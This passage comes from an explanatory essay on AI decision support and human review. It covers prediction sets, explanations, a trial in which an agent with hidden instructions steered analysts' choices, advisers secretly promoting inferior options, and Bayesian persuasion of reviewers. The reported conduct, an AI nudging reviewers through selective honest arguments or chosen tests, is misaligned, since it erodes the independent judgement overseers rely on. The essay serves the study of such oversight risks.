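Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested 600 participants, most of whom saw lists of AI-suggested answers that they could ignore. The three tasks were to recognise everyday objects photographed from odd angles and shown for less than a quarter of a second, to name the emotion in an online comment, and to say what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. In the main experiment, some participants had no help and some always saw the AI's three likeliest answers. Others saw lists made by conformal prediction, which included the correct answer about as often but averaged only 1.7 to 2.5 answers.

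On all three tasks, people were more accurate with the conformal lists than with either the fixed lists of three or no help. The benefit was greatest when the list contained only one answer. When the researchers lengthened the emotion task's lists from an average of 2.49 answers to 2.77, accuracy fell from 59.1 to 56.9 percent. They did not find that lists consistently saved time.

People with lists did better than both the AI alone and people without help only on the object task. On the emotion and naming tasks, people with lists did better than people without help, but the AI alone did better still. On the emotion task it was right 67.2 percent of the time, well above the people it was helping. An organisation that cared only about accuracy would have let the AI decide on those two tasks.

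Other experiments found smaller benefits or none. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang and Kamali, 2024) compared the lists with simpler displays, such as the AI's top answer. The lists were no better on easy images, and sometimes worse. They had some advantage on images unlike those the AI had learned from, especially when the lists were short.

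Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*, showed 15 people the AI's top answer for each image and another 15 a list of possible answers. Both groups were right 76 percent of the time, but the people with lists rated their trust in the AI at 8.0 out of 10, against 5.9 for the others. The experimenters chose some images because the top answer was wrong and the list contained the right one, so the test should have favoured lists. The study is small, but it gives a reason not to judge lists by how much reviewers like them.

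Lists can also become too long to be useful. In an image task with 100 categories, Babbar and colleagues found that a standard version of the method listed more than 15 possible answers for a fifth of the images. They fixed this by leaving out the list for cases that a person would probably handle better alone, which shortened the lists for the rest.

### Groups that get less help

In the object task, people without help were about equally good at identifying most kinds of object, but the AI's performance varied widely. It did badly on bandages, batteries, blankets, buckets and mobile phones, and people with lists tended to do worse on these objects than people without. Reviewers can't be relied on to make up for an AI's weak spots if its list steers them towards the same mistakes.

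This hardly matters for bandages, but it could for groups of patients or borrowers. In a second study of 600 people, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues had some participants guess people's occupations from photographs (*Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, 2024). Ordinary conformal lists raised the odds of a right answer (right answers divided by wrong ones) by 34 percent for photographs of younger people, but by only 8 percent for photographs of older people.

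Giving each group the same coverage, which many researchers had regarded as fair, widened the gap. The odds now rose by 37 percent for younger people and fell by 9 percent for older people. The AI was less accurate on older people, so it could reach the same coverage for them only by listing more occupations, and longer lists help less. The difference in average length between the groups with the shortest and longest lists grew from 0.75 occupations to 3.16.

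The estimates for older people are uncertain enough that the fall could be due to chance. But equal coverage also widened the gap between men and women in two other tasks, one with written biographies and one with recorded voices. Cresswell and colleagues recommend giving groups lists of similar length instead. The lists would then omit the correct answer more often for the group on which the AI is less accurate. An organisation may find that hard to defend to people in that group, even if they get better decisions on average.

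### A wildfire game with fewer moves

Unlike in diagnosis, where the right answer doesn't depend on what the doctor does, many reviewers approve a series of actions, each of which changes the situation they face next. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) studied such decisions in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, using a computer game in which 1,600 participants each fought ten wildfires.

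The map is a square of 100 tiles, some of them burning. On each turn the player puts out one burning tile. The fire then spreads by chance from the others to their healthy neighbours, more easily where there are more trees. A burning tile goes out by itself after three turns, so a careless player can waste water on a fire that was about to go out. The player's score is the number of healthy tiles left at the end.

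The researchers trained an AI to score every possible move, then rescaled the scores so that the best move had 1 and the worst had 0. The game offered all moves that scored within a distance ε of the best and faded out the rest, which the player could not select. Suppose that five tiles are burning:

| Tile | AI's score | ε = 0 | ε = 0.10 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | Offered | Offered | Offered |
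| B | 0.94 | | Offered | Offered |
| C | 0.91 | | Offered | Offered |
| D | 0.60 | | | Offered |
| E | 0.00 | | | Offered |

With ε at 0 the AI in effect plays the game, and with ε at 1 the player can choose any move. In between, the player gets many options when several moves look about equally good and few when one stands out. Unlike conformal prediction, the rule doesn't guarantee that the options include the best move a set share of the time. It is based on the assumption that a move with nearly the same score can't be much worse.

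### Finding the best cut-off

The best ε depends on how well people choose among the moves they get, so the researchers had to find it by letting people play rather than calculate it from the AI's scores. Testing every possible value would take far too many games, so they needed results at one value to be informative about nearby values. They added a small random amount, usually less than 0.02, to the scores of all moves except the best. A move just below the cut-off is then offered on some turns and not on others, so the average result changes gradually as ε rises instead of jumping when a move crosses the cut-off.

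Their search method uses this smoothness. It splits the range from 0 to 1 in half and has people play games at the midpoint of each half, 0.25 and 0.75. It drops any interval that does clearly worse than the best one, cuts the remaining intervals in half, and tests the new midpoints with more games each, so most of the games go to settings that might be the best. When the researchers tried the method on their recorded games, it came closer to the best setting than a method that spread the same number of games evenly over 100 settings.

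Players did best with ε around 0.10. Their results were then 29.65 percent better than those of people choosing from all moves, and 2.31 percent better than those of the AI alone. The reward counts each tile that catches fire as a loss, so players with the short list lost about 30 percent less forest than people choosing from all moves. If people choosing from all moves lost 100 tiles, the AI alone would lose about 72 and people with the short list about 70.

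Nearly all of the improvement over people alone therefore came from the AI. The extra 2 percent is still notable because adding a weaker partner to a stronger one often makes the result worse, as it did on two of Cresswell and colleagues' tasks. The players had the same map as the AI, so they had no extra information to contribute. Most likely, the AI's ranking is least reliable when scores are nearly tied, so people could sometimes improve on it in those cases, while the rule kept them from choosing moves that were probably bad.

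The 2 percent may be slightly too high, since the researchers seem to have chosen the best setting from the same games they used to measure it. But several settings beat both the people and the AI, so the result probably isn't luck. The researchers call the task a toy game. It gives a result within minutes, which makes ε easy to tune, and a bad choice of ε does no real harm. They also used the same ε in every situation, and suggest that varying it might work better.

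### Answers that the list takes away

Decisions can improve on average even when many people get worse ones. In the invented example, the doctor was right in 75 of 100 cases alone and in 81 with short lists. Suppose the doctor alone would have been right in 4 of the 10 cases where the list omits the correct diagnosis. The list makes those 4 answers wrong, so it must have corrected 10 others to produce the net gain of 6. The 4 patients have a fair complaint, because their doctor would have diagnosed them correctly if the software had not removed the right answer.

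Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) call this counterfactual harm in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*. Nobody can observe it directly, because the same doctor can't diagnose the same patient both with and without the list. The researchers estimate it by assuming that someone who finds the right answer on a long list would also find it on a shorter list that still contains it. Under that assumption, the harm is the share of cases in which the person was right alone and the list would have left out the right answer. A hospital can calculate this from its doctors' past diagnoses before showing them any lists.

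The assumption is plausible but impossible to test. If the researchers assume only that shorter lists help on average when they contain the right answer, they can only estimate a range for the harm. In the example, that range is 4 to 23 cases in 100. The upper figure adds the 19 cases in which the doctor, working alone, was wrong even though the right answer was on the list. The researchers acknowledge that the range is often wide.

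The researchers tested the idea on data from the experiments with distorted photographs. Every system that removed options caused some harm. To limit harm to 1 percent of cases, they had to give up the most accurate lists.

Their method lets an organisation set such a limit in advance. With 99 past decisions and a limit of 5 percent, the designer may use a list length only if it would have excluded the right answer in at most four of the decisions that people had got right. The limit applies to the average over all cases. It also treats all mistakes as equally bad, but a hospital would presumably want to allow far fewer missed cancers than missed rashes.

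### What 90 percent coverage does not promise

The label "90 percent coverage" above a list of possible diagnoses describes an average over many patients. Hullman and colleagues stress that it is not the chance that a particular patient's list contains the right diagnosis, though a doctor may well read it that way. Suppose that 80 of 100 patients are easy to diagnose and 78 of their lists contain the right answer, while only 12 of the lists for the 20 hard patients do. Overall coverage is 90 percent, but a hard patient's list has only a 60 percent chance of containing the right diagnosis, and hard patients are the ones for whom the doctor most needs help. No method can guarantee the same coverage for every individual patient without assumptions about how the data arise.

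Even the average coverage is approximate. With 99 past cases, it can easily be 5 or 6 percentage points above or below 90%, depending on which cases the clinic happened to use. Using more past cases reduces this error but doesn't help if the patients change. Lists calibrated in winter may miss the right diagnosis more often in summer, when different skin conditions are common.

Hullman and colleagues also object that the list leaves out information. The AI gave psoriasis a probability of 0.50 and the fungal infection 0.15, but the doctor sees only that both are possible. If the probabilities were accurate, a doctor could weigh them against the harm of each mistake to find the best action. A doctor can't do this with the list alone, and people use such lists in different ways. In image-labelling experiments, some participants chose an answer and then checked whether it was listed, while others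 read the list first and considered only the options on it.

These habits can affect results more than the coverage does. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates two extreme users that resemble those in Hullman and colleagues' analysis. One always recognises the right answer if it is listed, and the other picks from the list at random. With three answers and 90 percent coverage, the first is right 90 percent of the time and the second 30 percent. If the designer raises coverage to 99 percent by listing six answers, the first improves to 99 percent and the second falls to 16.5 percent. A designer therefore has to know which of these users the real reviewers resemble.

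A list may also leave out the possibility that matters most. In the example, the software dropped melanoma because its probability was only 0.07. Suppose that missing a melanoma does 100 times as much harm as an unnecessary referral to a specialist. If an unnecessary referral counts as 1 unit of harm, referring no patients like this one causes an average of 7 units per patient, and referring all of them causes at most 1, so the doctor should refer the patient. A strict list would rule out the diagnosis that justifies the referral. Newer methods can account for such harms when building the list, but Hullman and colleagues point out that somebody first has to specify how much harm each error does.

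Lists can still be useful under their analysis. People don't use probabilities perfectly either, and a list may direct a busy doctor's attention to a few conditions worth checking. A doctor who mainly wants to avoid the worst outcome can also use a list to choose the action whose worst result across all the listed conditions is least bad.

### Tuning to results instead of coverage

One answer to these objections is to tune the list for better outcomes rather than for coverage. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez chose their cut-off based on how often people ended up right, and the wildfire researchers chose theirs based on how much forest survived. A strict list tuned this way can work even if the reviewer misunderstands coverage, because the tuning accounts for how people use the list. Hullman and colleagues regard this kind of testing as useful but fragile. If nobody knows why a certain length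 worked best, a small change in the task or the reviewers could make it the wrong length. They would prefer experiments to identify which strategy people are using.

Designers can also make lists that serve several kinds of user at once. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* deals with tasks that have many rare categories, which ordinary lists tend to miss. In its simulations, an adjusted method raised accuracy for the worst-served categories and lowered it only slightly for the best-served ones. The simulated users were formulas, so the result still needs testing on people.

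Choosing the list of options that maximizes accuracy can also produce lists that no reviewer would accept. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three possible answers, whose probabilities are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. When the first answer is right, the person guesses at random among all three. When the second or third is right, the person sometimes mistakes it for the first but never confuses the two with each other. With all three on the list, the person is right 49 percent of the time. If the software removes the most likely answer, the person always chooses correctly when either remaining answer is right, and accuracy rises to 60 percent.

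Conformal prediction would never produce that list, because it keeps the most likely answers. So the list that leads to the most accurate decisions can depend on the reviewer's mistakes as well as the AI's probabilities. De Toni and colleagues prove that no known fast method can find the best list in general, but they offer a quick approximation that often comes close in simulations. The example also shows that choosing a list for its average accuracy can harm some people. Everyone whose correct answer is the first one now gets a wrong decision, including the third of them whom the reviewer would have judged correctly without the software.

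### Five options at the bakery's bank

The bakery's bank could not simply copy the clinic's method. Conformal prediction needs past cases with known right answers, and the bank doesn't know whether a borrower who failed to repay $80,000 would have repaid $40,000. If it treated experienced officers' decisions as the right answers, 90 percent coverage would mean only that the list usually contains what an officer would have chosen, including the officers' mistakes. The wildfire method needs only results, not right answers, but a five-year loan takes years to produce a result.

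A more serious problem here is that the scoring rule can hide the better option when the model lacks relevant information. Suppose the model scores an $80,000 loan at 1.00 and a $40,000 loan at 0.60, based on rising sales and a clean repayment record. With ε at 0.10, the officer would not see the smaller loan, even though the hotel email, which the software did not use in its scoring, makes it the better choice. A filter on options can therefore undo the benefit of showing an officer the right information. The wildfire players did not have this problem because the AI had the whole map.

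The bank also has little to gain from a shorter list, because an officer can read all five possible decisions in a few seconds. The officer spends the time on the 46-page file. A doctor who faces hundreds of possible skin conditions has much more to gain, and there is some evidence of this from practice. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez cite a study of a Google tool that gives clinicians a set of possible skin conditions. Doctors and nurses who used it improved their diagnoses in one of every 8 to 10 cases.

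If the bank shortens the list anyway, it has a better case for an "Other" button than the photograph experiment suggests, because its officers often know things the model doesn't. It could ask officers who use the button to name the fact the model lacked. The bank can check a reason like "hotel contract ends in spring", but "seems risky" may be the kind of guess that strict lists are meant to prevent.

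## Does explaining the preferred option inform reviewers or persuade them?

The bank's screen will probably mark one option as recommended and give a reason, however many options it shows. For the bakery, the reason is "The predicted chance of default is 4 percent, below the bank's limit of 6 percent." A reason like this could help the officer notice when the recommendation is wrong, or just make the officer more willing to click "lend".

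Accuracy alone doesn't show whether an explanation informed or persuaded the reviewer. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, 80 of them right, and a bank officer who can't tell good ones from bad accepts 70 percent of each kind. The officer decides correctly 62 times, by accepting 56 good recommendations and rejecting 6 bad ones. Adding a well-written reason to each recommendation then raises acceptance to 90 percent for both kinds. The officer now decides correctly 74 times, but rejects only 2 of the 20 bad recommendations. Accuracy rose only because the officer agreed more often, and the bank would have got 80 decisions right by accepting every recommendation.

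### Reasons that raise agreement, right or wrong

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that explanations had seemed to improve decisions in earlier experiments only where the AI alone did better than people did, with or without its help. They therefore tested an AI about as accurate as its users, so that people could gain little just by agreeing with it more. Participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school entrance test.

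People working with the AI performed better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not increase that improvement. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

Language models can now write fluent reasons, which also seem to persuade. The Harvard Business School working paper *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 228 evaluators screened 48 entries to a global health competition. Some worked alone, some saw a language model's recommendation to pass or fail each entry, and some saw the recommendation with written reasons. Over 3,002 decisions, evaluators with AI help were 19 percentage points more likely to agree with the AI's recommendation than those working alone, and the effect was strongest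 when the AI advised rejection.

In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers isolated the effect of the written reasons. On criteria that call for personal judgement, evaluators followed recommendations with reasons 12 percentage points more often than recommendations without them. Judged against specialists' in-depth assessments, both groups with AI help screened better than the group without it, but the group given reasons did no better than the group given only recommendations. Lane and colleagues worry that persuasive reasons for rejection may lead evaluators to screen out unusually promising entries. A competition would be unlikely to discover this, because nobody reviews rejected entries again.

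### When checking the reason is cheap

People may ignore the content of explanations because using it isn't worth the effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) tested this idea in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to find the exit of a maze, and a simulated AI suggested an answer. They could solve the maze themselves, check the AI's explanation, or accept the answer.

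When the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to follow, such as a route drawn through the maze, people accepted fewer wrong answers than without an explanation. This benefit shrank when the maze was easier, because people needed the explanation less, or when the explanation was harder to read. Paying people more for right answers also reduced overreliance. So at least some overreliance happens because people choose not to make the effort to check the AI's answer, and a designer can change how much effort checking takes.

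A route through a maze is an unusual explanation, however, because it shows whether the AI's answer is right. If the route crosses a wall, the AI is wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help only to the extent that they let a person verify the AI's answer. Fok and Weld use this to account for the field's conflicting results, since the explanations in most earlier experiments didn't make verification possible. They also think that for most tasks, no kind of explanation makes verification easy.

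Lending is one of these tasks. The bakery's officer could quickly check that the model estimated 4 percent and that the bank's limit is 6 percent. Both are true, but lending $80,000 is still a mistake because of the hotel. Checking a reason can expose it as false, but can't establish that it is enough to justify the decision. Reviewers can easily mistake a true reason for a sufficient one, and a reason that passes a check may persuade them more than one nobody checked.

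Radiology lies in between, because a radiologist can check a statement about an image against the image. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues collected 2,020 assessments of patient cases from radiologists. Some radiologists had no help. The others saw one of three outputs from a language model: a bare diagnosis, a comparison of several possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

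Step-by-step reasoning worked best, improving accuracy by 12.2 percent over no help, 7.2 percent over the diagnosis alone and 9.7 percent over the list of alternatives. The researchers think that radiologists could follow the reasoning and notice where it went wrong. This is probably the best evidence that an argument for a single answer can inform experts, and it counts against the expectation that showing several possibilities works better.

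In an earlier experiment with less encouraging results, *Care to Explain?*, Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) had 220 physicians read chest X-rays with AI advice. For some, the explanation marked the relevant part of the image, and for others it showed similar images from past cases. When the advice was correct, the physicians were right 92.8 percent of the time with the marked image and 85.3 percent with the past cases. When the advice was wrong, those figures fell to 23.6 and 26.1 percent.

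A mark on the image is easy to check, so Fok and Weld's theory suggests it should have helped physicians catch bad advice, but it didn't. Perhaps this is because a mark shows where to look but not what should be there, while a written step such as "the left lung base is clear" can be plainly false. This is a guess, because no experiment has directly compared marks and written steps on the same cases.

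### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

These tasks all have right answers, but many of the decisions that people now make with AI agents don't, at least not when they are made. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports a randomised trial of such decisions, in which fifty professional analysts spent about an hour evaluating a programme with Claude Code. Anthropic announced the trial in October in *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026).

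The programme was a farm advisory service at Greenfields, a fictional cooperative, and about 40 percent of members had enrolled. The analysts had to recommend whether to extend or end it. The board wanted productivity to rise by about 3 to 4 percent but hadn't defined productivity, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a detailed Chinese account with a sensational headline. The analysts therefore had to make four choices, each between two defensible options.

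For every analyst and every choice, a virtual coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to raise that option when the analysis reached that choice and to make the best honest case for it. The instructions barred it from lying, inventing data or hiding unwelcome results, and allowed it to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts didn't know about the coin flip. If the agent had not influenced them, they would have agreed with it about half the time.

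| Choice | The two options | Analysts who took the agent's side |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield for each unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weighting | Count every farm equally, or count large producers more | 90% |
| Comparison | Compare changes since enrolment with changes on other farms, or compare current levels and adjust for differences between farms | 82% |
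| Farms covered | Enrolled farms only, or the whole membership | 81% |

Averaged over the four choices, analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86 percent of the time. An analyst's chance of choosing a given option was therefore about 86 percent if the agent favoured it and 14 percent if the agent favoured the other one. The agent's influence on the choice is the difference, 72 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 60 to 83).

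Some of this influence was on analysts who had no opinion yet. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that the agent gave its view before the analyst had taken a position on 77 percent of the choices, and that on 39 percent the analyst never took a position or asked about alternatives. But analysts also gave up opinions they already had. In the 38 cases where an analyst stated a preference before the agent did, the analyst switched 60 percent of the time when the agent disagreed and 6 percent of the time when it agreed. One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the material and writing a plan. The agent wrote the code, then argued against two of the plan's choices, and the analyst accepted its recommendation in a single line.

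The effect on the final recommendation was smaller. When the agent favoured extending the programme, 54 percent of analysts recommended extending it, compared with 36 percent when the agent favoured ending it. After adjustment the difference was 17 points, which was not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level (p = 0.069). With only 50 people, the true effect could be zero or substantial.

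The agent could also have influenced the outcome indirectly, because each of the four choices moved the estimated benefit by several percentage points. By the time an analyst reached the recommendation, the estimate was usually already above or below the board's 3 to 4 percent. Herdağdelen and colleagues predicted the analysts' advice to extend or end the programme from the agent's four coin flips alone. They were right 82 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common recommendation. They hadn't registered this analysis in advance, so another trial should repeat it. But the result makes sense, and it means that a reviewer who examines only the final recommendation may arrive after the important decisions.

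### What the analysts said afterwards

After finishing, the analysts explained each choice in writing, without access to their conversation with the agent. Most correctly remembered their choices. Seventy-seven percent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent. Fifty-two percent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Analysts who had followed the agent on all four choices rated their confidence in their conclusion at 71 out of 100, compared with 73 for those who had departed from it at least once.

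It is easy to read too much into the 15 percent, because the questions asked why the analyst had preferred one option to the other. That invites a reason rather than a source, just as a doctor explaining a prescription seldom mentions the textbook. Repeating an argument also doesn't prove that the analyst was careless, since people repeat arguments they have examined and found good.

But these figures do rule out checking on reviewers by asking them to explain their decisions. If a bank asks its officers to write a reason for every approval, an officer who thought about the loan and one who copied what was on the screen will both give sensible reasons. Turner's *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026), a data scientist's commentary on the trial, makes the same point about asking people how much they relied on AI.

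The trial has several limits. Its agent was told to take a side and defend it, which ordinary agents aren't. The trial used only one task, with artificial data. The analysts knew the statistical methods but not farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' professional experience. The researchers registered their plan only after the first 17 participants had started. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that experience, education and trust in AI didn't reliably reduce the agent's influence. However, a sample of 50 could easily miss a moderate difference between groups.

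The trial also can't show how much of the influence came from the arguments, because every agent argued for its side and no group saw a recommendation alone. Analysts might have followed "I'd use yield per hectare" nearly as often without any reasons. Lane and colleagues' comparison suggests that reasons add some influence, but it used a different task.

An agent can favor certain options even when nobody tells it which to prefer. When the researchers ran the agent without assigned preferences, it chose the same five options in 91 percent of runs. They did not test whether analysts defer as much to an agent's ordinary preferences as to those it is told to defend.

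### When it is reasonable to follow advice

The researchers had picked options that a competent analyst could defend, so an analyst who followed the agent on every choice didn't make a mistake, and the concept of overreliance doesn't apply.

The agent was also useful. Six of the 11 analysts who chose to work without AI made errors in method or code serious enough to invalidate their results, compared with three of the 50 who used the agent. The median analyst took 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without it. Because the 11 chose for themselves, they may have differed from the others in skill or care, but the gap in errors is too large to dismiss.

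Fok and Weld distinguish two ways of grading a decision to rely on an AI. An outcome grade depends on whether the AI was right. A strategy grade depends on whether relying on it was sensible given what the person could know beforehand. An analyst who has never worked with farm data and relies on an honest argument from a capable assistant would get a fairly good strategy grade, even if the assistant was wrong.

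The analysts couldn't know that the agent would have argued just as well for the other option. They presumably thought it favoured one because it had compared the two. Their deference was reasonable on that assumption, since a preference based on a comparison is evidence about which option is better. But the assumption was false, and a preference chosen by coin flip is not evidence, even when every sentence of the argument for it is true.

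With an ordinary agent the assumption is partly true, since its preferences come from training and may reflect good practice. But everyone who uses the agent gets the same preferences. If twenty consultancies evaluate the programme with the same agent and reach the same conclusion, a board may take this as twenty opinions when it is closer to one. IT之家 reports that the researchers warn of such false consensus, including in reviews of AI safety. The board also takes a signature on a report as a sign of independent judgement, but it is a less reliable sign than it used to be.

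It matters much more when an adviser's aim is bad, and users can't easily tell. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes a randomised experiment by Sabour, Liu and 14 colleagues, in which 233 people rated four options before and after consulting an AI adviser. They faced everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend. One option in each set was the best under the circumstances. Some advisers were neutral, while others had a hidden instruction to promote an inferior option.

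Advisers with the hidden instruction multiplied the odds that participants preferred the inferior option by about five to eight. If one person in five would have preferred it anyway, multiplying the odds by five raises that to five in nine. Preferences shifted by up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and 20 in the emotional ones. In the financial decisions, 97.5 percent of participants with the neutral adviser called it helpful, but so did 86.8 percent of those whose adviser had only the hidden aim and 78.9 percent of those whose adviser also had a set of influence tactics. A bank that asked its officers whether the explanations were helpful would therefore learn very little about whether the explanations had swayed them.

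### How honest evidence can steer a perfect reviewer

Even a more careful reviewer can be swayed. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), Kamenica and Gentzkow describe a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants to convict only the guilty. The prosecutor may not lie or hide results, but may choose which investigation to carry out. That choice can double the number of convictions, even though the judge reasons perfectly and knows exactly how the investigation works.

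The same calculation applies to a system that proposes decisions. Suppose 30 percent of its proposals are good, and the reviewer approves any proposal with at least a 50 percent chance of being good. Without further evidence, the reviewer rejects every proposal, because each has only a 30 percent chance of being good. A perfect test would let the reviewer approve exactly the 30 good proposals in every 100.

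Now suppose that the company behind the system wants approvals and can choose the test. It chooses one that every good proposal passes, along with a share *q* of the bad ones. Of 100 proposals, 30 good ones and 70 × *q* bad ones pass, so a proposal that passes is good with probability

30 / (30 + 70*q*).

The reviewer approves if this is at least one half, which means that 70*q* can be at most 30, so *q* can be at most 3/7. At that value the test sorts the proposals like this:

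| Per 100 proposals | Good | Bad | Chance of being good | Reviewer's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 30 | 30 | 50% | Approve |
| Fail | 0 | 40 | 0% | Reject |

The reviewer approves 60 of the 100 proposals, and half of those 60 are bad. No other test could get the company more approvals. The reviewer approves a group only if at least half its proposals are good, and only 30 of the 100 are good, so at most 60 can be approved. In general, the largest share a sender can get approved is the share of good proposals divided by the confidence the reviewer requires.

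The reviewer gains nothing from this test compared with rejecting everything, despite having read real evidence and drawn the right conclusion from it each time. Someone who approves at 50 percent must consider a bad approval as harmful as a good one is beneficial, so 30 good and 30 bad approvals cancel out.

The earlier lender with riskier applicants is a more extreme case. Of its applicants, 80 percent would repay, and it needs at least a five-in-six chance of repayment to approve a loan. A sender could get 0.8 ÷ 5/6, or 96 percent, of the applicants approved. For every 100 applicants, the lender would earn $800,000 on the 80 good borrowers and lose $800,000 on 16 bad ones, so it would make nothing. It would have made $420,000 by phoning the applicants' customers.

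On a screen, the test might be a tick beside "meets lending policy", and choosing the test would mean choosing how strict the criteria for the tick are. A developer who keeps adjusting those criteria until officers approve more loans is searching for the test that best serves the company, even if the developer intends no harm. A training process that rewards an agent for each approval carries out the same search.

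The Greenfields analysts show another way of choosing a test. Four choices with two options each make 16 possible analyses, all defensible. An agent trying to get the board to extend the programme could look for a combination that puts the benefit above 4 percent. It could then present that analysis with an honest argument for each step, and a reviewer who checked every step would find nothing wrong.

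### What the model assumes about the reviewer

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the reviewer knows how often bad proposals pass. Real reviewers rarely know this, which generally leaves them worse off. An officer who believes the tick screens out nearly all bad loans will approve everything with a tick, so the company could tick all 100 proposals.

The model also assumes that the sender has to report the result whatever it is. If the sender can see the evidence first and leave out whatever is unfavourable, an ideal reviewer who knows what evidence exists is better protected, because they treat an omission as bad news. If a summary didn't mention the borrower's largest customer, for example, the reviewer would have reason to ask about that customer.

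Real people don't seem suspicious enough to do this. In laboratory games reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders tended to withhold poor results, and receivers overestimated the withheld results. The bakery's officer is in a weaker position still, because nothing on the screen suggests that there was an email to withhold.

Under the model, an organisation can protect its reviewers by choosing the test itself or by requiring more confidence before a proposal is approved. If it requires a 90 percent chance that a proposal is good, a sender can get only 33 proposals in 100 approved, of which 30 are good. This requirement has to be a firm rule. A reviewer who decides case by case will be tempted to approve a proposal with a 60 percent chance of being good, because approving it is better than rejecting it. A sender that expects the reviewer to give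 in will go back to the weaker test.

Another protection is to let someone argue the other side. Suppose a rival wants rejections and can run its own test on the 60 proposals that passed. Half are good, which is just enough for the reviewer to approve them. The rival could prove that a few are good. Slightly less than half of the rest would then be good, so the reviewer would reject all of the rest. The company can prevent this only by separating good proposals from bad ones itself. In *Competition in Persuasion* (2017), Gentzkow and Kamenica work out the conditions under which adding rivals makes evidence more informative.

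### Evidence without a recommendation

Tim Miller, a computer scientist, argues in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) that systems which recommend an answer and then justify it give people little reason to think and leave them only the choice of accepting or rejecting it. He proposes an alternative called evaluative AI, which makes no recommendation. The person chooses which possibilities to consider, and the system supplies evidence for and against each one. A loan officer, for example, could ask about lending $40,000 and get a list of facts for and against it.

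Designers can measure which way a fact points, and how strongly, with a quantity called weight of evidence. For a fact *e* about a borrower, it is

log [ P(*e* if the borrower would repay) / P(*e* if the borrower would default) ].

Positive weights favour lending and negative weights count against it. With logarithms to base 2, the riskier lender's applicants start at 2, because four repay for every one who defaults. Lending makes sense above 2.32, which corresponds to five repayments for every default. Passing the phone check adds 1.58 and failing it subtracts 2.81. A website adds only 0.26, too little to justify a loan by itself, but a website and trade association membership together bring the total to 2.53.

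An officer could read such a list quickly and see which facts carry the most weight. The weights add up properly only if the facts are independent, so double counting is still a risk.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested displays based on weight of evidence in *Towards the New XAI*. People who saw evidence for and against each hypothesis made more accurate decisions than people who saw a recommendation with an explanation or an explanation alone. Compared with the group given a recommendation, they relied less on the AI when it was wrong but rejected good advice slightly more often.

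Dropping the recommendation may also help people learn. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) reports three experiments in which people made choices about nutrition with simulated AI advice. When people saw a recommendation with an explanation, they chose better but learned nothing they could use later without help. When they saw only the explanation and had to reach the answer themselves, they chose better and learned. Learning matters for officers because they are supposed to catch the errors of a system they use every day.

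Evaluative AI takes more effort to use, and an officer with thirty files due by Friday may want an answer. If the officer considers only one possibility, evidence for and against it won't reveal the others. Someone also still chooses the evidence. The system could list three facts for a loan and three weak ones against it, in which case the sender is still designing the test. Spitzer and colleagues' result is another reason for caution, because their radiologists did better with reasoning towards one diagnosis than with a comparison of several. However, that comparison included the model's view of the likely diagnoses, so it wasn't quite what Miller proposed.

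### Hearing the case for the other side

A less drastic change is to keep the recommendation and add the strongest case for an option the system rejected. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) is the closest test of this. Judges answered questions about stories they couldn't read. Sometimes two people who had read the story argued for different answers, and sometimes one person argued for a single answer, which was wrong half the time. In either case, they could show the judge quotations from the story. Judges were right 84 percent of the time when they heard both sides and 74 percent when they heard one.

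The single advocate resembles the agent at Greenfields, since each was assigned its side at random. But these judges resisted persuasion much better than the analysts did. Their questions had right answers that could be settled with quotations, and they knew that the advocate might be defending a wrong answer. If this knowledge explains the difference, a warning such as "this agent argues for whichever option it mentions first" might help on its own.

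Language models can argue in place of people. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used a similar task in which software checked the quotations. People who read a debate between two models were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for people without help.

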